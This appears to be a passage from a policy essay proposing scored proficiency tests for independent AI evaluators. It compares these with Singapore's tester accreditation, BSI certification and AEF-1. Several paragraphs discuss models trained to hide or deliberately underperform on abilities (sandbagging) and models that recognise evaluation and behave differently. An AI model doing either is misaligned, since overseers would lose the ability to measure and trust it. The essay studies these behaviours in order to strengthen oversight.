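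An organiser can make the task harder by training the locked model to imitate a real weaker model, which Taylor and colleagues found harder to detect than a model that had learned from instructions to underperform. The organiser can also withhold worked answers, so that participants must produce their own. But the best reply is to treat failure as stronger evidence than success. An evaluator who cannot recover an ability that one example would restore has a problem, even if natural capabilities differ from locked ones. Because success on a locked model shows less, the round should also include an ordinary model with a panel's reference score.

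Skill with one generation of models may also not carry over to the next. The best open-weight models are some months behind the leading commercial ones, so participants would always practise on slightly older models. Even a change of tasks can make a good method less effective, as Palisade Research found in its second security competition. Habits such as reading failed runs and checking whether the budget has run out should remain useful, but knowledge of a particular model's quirks will not.

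The organiser could test whether scores carry over to newer models by including an older and a newer model in the same round and checking whether the evaluators who did best on one also did best on the other. A weak relationship would mean that scores go out of date quickly. Until someone has collected such data, an evaluator's score should carry a date and the name of the model, and customers should give it less weight after a year.

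Like a laboratory's score, an evaluator's score would apply to only one kind of work. A good score in a software repair round would be little evidence of how well an evaluator tests a model in another language. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) note in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that automated judges were least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili in the institutes' third joint exercise. An evaluator who relied on such a judge could pass a round in English and still report misleading results for tests in Kiswahili.

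Models may recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. NAAIMES warns that a model may have noticed even if it doesn't say so. This does little harm in the reproduction test, because everyone uses the same model with the same prompts. In the elicitation test, an evaluator who makes the tasks look more like ordinary work might get a higher score, and would deserve it. But if nobody manages this, and recognition lowers the panel's score and the participants' scores by the same amount, R will not show that they have all underestimated the model. R only measures how an evaluator compares with the reference, which would be too low as well.

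Like laboratories, evaluators will know they are being tested and may assign their best people to the test. A cap on person-hours helps a little, but the organiser would have to trust participants to report their hours accurately.

### Leaks, dangerous tasks and cost

Tasks from one round may leak into the training data of later models, and ISED says evaluators should consider withholding test sets at risk of this. A proficiency scheme can avoid much of the problem by using new tasks in each round and publishing the old ones as practice material. The new tasks may be harder or easier than the old, but R partly corrects for this because the organiser measures S_basic and S_ref on the same tasks that participants receive.

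However, new tasks bring new faults. The UK AI Security Institute's *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* sets checks for people who write evaluation tasks, and a proficiency round would need checks at least as strict. Task writers must provide evidence that a leading model or a person can complete at least one sample. They must also run the evaluation on a leading model, read the logs for errors that could lower its score, and write tests for any special tools or scoring code. For a proficiency round, it would be safer to show that every task has a solution, since a broken task lowers all the scores and nobody can detect the fault from the scores alone.

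The organiser cannot send dozens of firms tasks about weapons, or a model with a planted ability to do them, so most rounds would have to use harmless substitutes. For example, the organiser could hide a model's ability to repair software or solve textbook chemistry problems. Eliciting these abilities takes much of the same technical work as eliciting dangerous ones, though an evaluator may also need expert knowledge to tell whether an answer about a pathogen is right. Government institutes could test that knowledge in small, closed rounds among themselves, with little publicity.

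The international network of evaluators has only ten members. Adan and colleagues examined what each member did in the three published joint exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models, while Kenya and Canada have no documented role in running a model in any of the three. Fewer than ten institutes have therefore shown that they can carry out a whole evaluation.

Having few participants matters less in this design than in most chemical schemes, because the organiser supplies the correct values and the test could therefore score even a single participant. With five participants, however, it couldn't estimate how far evaluators in general disagree or keep the participants properly anonymous.

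The objection about cost is harder to answer. The AI Security Institute's average for long cyber tasks is about $10 an attempt. At that price, trying 20 methods on 50 tuning tasks would cost $10,000, and the final run on 100 tasks would cost another $1,000. The 160 person-hours are four weeks of one person's work, so a panel of three teams would need twelve person-weeks before the round opened.

Repeated rounds increase the cost. Adan and colleagues studied twelve African evaluation projects and found that all of them relied on time-limited resources, such as research grants or free credits from cloud companies. A team funded this way might pay for one round and have no money for the next. If only rich organisations could afford to take part, the scores would also reflect their budgets.

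The organiser can reduce the cost by choosing a smaller model and lending computing time to evaluators who need it, as long as they still run the tests themselves. It can also hold the cheap reproduction test often and the elicitation test once a year, and require evaluators to pass the reproduction test before they take the elicitation test. According to UK AISI, France's institute similarly advises starting evaluations in general with light tests that show whether deeper work is worthwhile.

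Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that leading AI companies pay into a common fund, with the first money coming through the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body. The fund is meant for assessments of AI models, but it could also pay for proficiency rounds. Companies might prefer evaluators who find little, so they should have no say in the tasks or pass marks. But the conflict of interest is milder than in an ordinary evaluation because no company's product is being tested.

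### What existed by late 2026

By October 2026, Singapore had gone furthest in checking the testers themselves. On 14 October, its media and technology regulator announced the first five firms accredited to test AI applications, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026). They are AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. The accreditation covers specific kinds of testing, so a firm may be qualified for some and not others.

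AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* gives the criteria for accreditation. Assessors check a firm's claimed testing services against guidelines such as the government's starter kit for testing applications built on language models. They also look at its track record, finances and capacity. Firms pay no fee but must reapply after 12 months, partly because the field changes so fast. Chee (2026), in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*, describes similar technical, operational and financial checks.

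This is useful to a buyer who would otherwise rely on reputation, and the yearly renewal suits the subject. But the published criteria don't require firms to test a common model or report a score that someone checks against a known answer. Singapore's institute was certainly competent by any such criteria, and it still made an error in the GSM8K pilot. A firm with sound procedures and experienced staff could make a similar one.

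Other schemes are further from a proficiency test. ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025) reports that the British standards company BSI is accredited to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI. The certificate covers management procedures, so a company could hold one without ever having measured a capability. Singal's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* (2026) reports that BSI has since added schemes that cover the performance of language models, but these seem to be aimed at AI products, not the competence of outside evaluators.

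Evaluators also have more written guidance than they did a year earlier. Besides the network's guide, they have AEF-1, a 2025 standard for independent evaluations that Adan and colleagues describe. Its minimum conditions include enough access to the model, enough computing power and time, and freedom to choose the methods and present the results. A reader can use it to judge whether an evaluator had a fair chance to do good work, but not to judge the quality of the evaluation itself.

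The table compares these efforts with a proficiency test. Taylor and colleagues' exercise has the most similar design. A referee applied winning conditions that the teams knew in advance. To win, the testers had to give at least a 90% probability that a model was hiding something when it was, and no more than 50% when it was harmless, and they had to do so for every model. But the exercise was meant to test detection methods, and only one team of testers took part.

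| What exists | What it has in common with a proficiency test | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore's accreditation | Checks the competence of individual firms, for a limited period | A common sample, a known answer and a score |
| Certification of AI management | Accredited outside assessors | Any measurement of a model |
| Network guidance and AEF-1 | Agreed practices and conditions | A sample, a known answer and a score |
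| The institutes' joint exercises | Several evaluators and common models | Answers fixed in advance, a score for each institute and regular rounds |
| Taylor and colleagues' exercise | Known answers, harmless controls, time limits and preset criteria | More than one team, and regular rounds |

Accreditation bodies also check the organisers of laboratory schemes. In May 2026, for example, Britain's accreditation service, UKAS (2026), accredited the testing company LGC as an organiser under ISO/IEC 17043. An AI scheme would need the same check, because if the reference score were wrong, every participant would be misjudged.

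Professional bodies could supply some of the rest. Partnership on AI's *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem* recommends that associations of AI assurers agree on what competence means, vet applicants and expel members who break the rules. Governments are also beginning to take an interest. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) describes an accreditation and certification framework in Dubai's financial centre, and bills in Nigeria and Kenya under which regulators would accredit AI auditors. If those bills pass, the regulators will have to decide how auditors qualify. A scored test on a model with a known answer would be harder for an unskilled auditor to pass than an interview.
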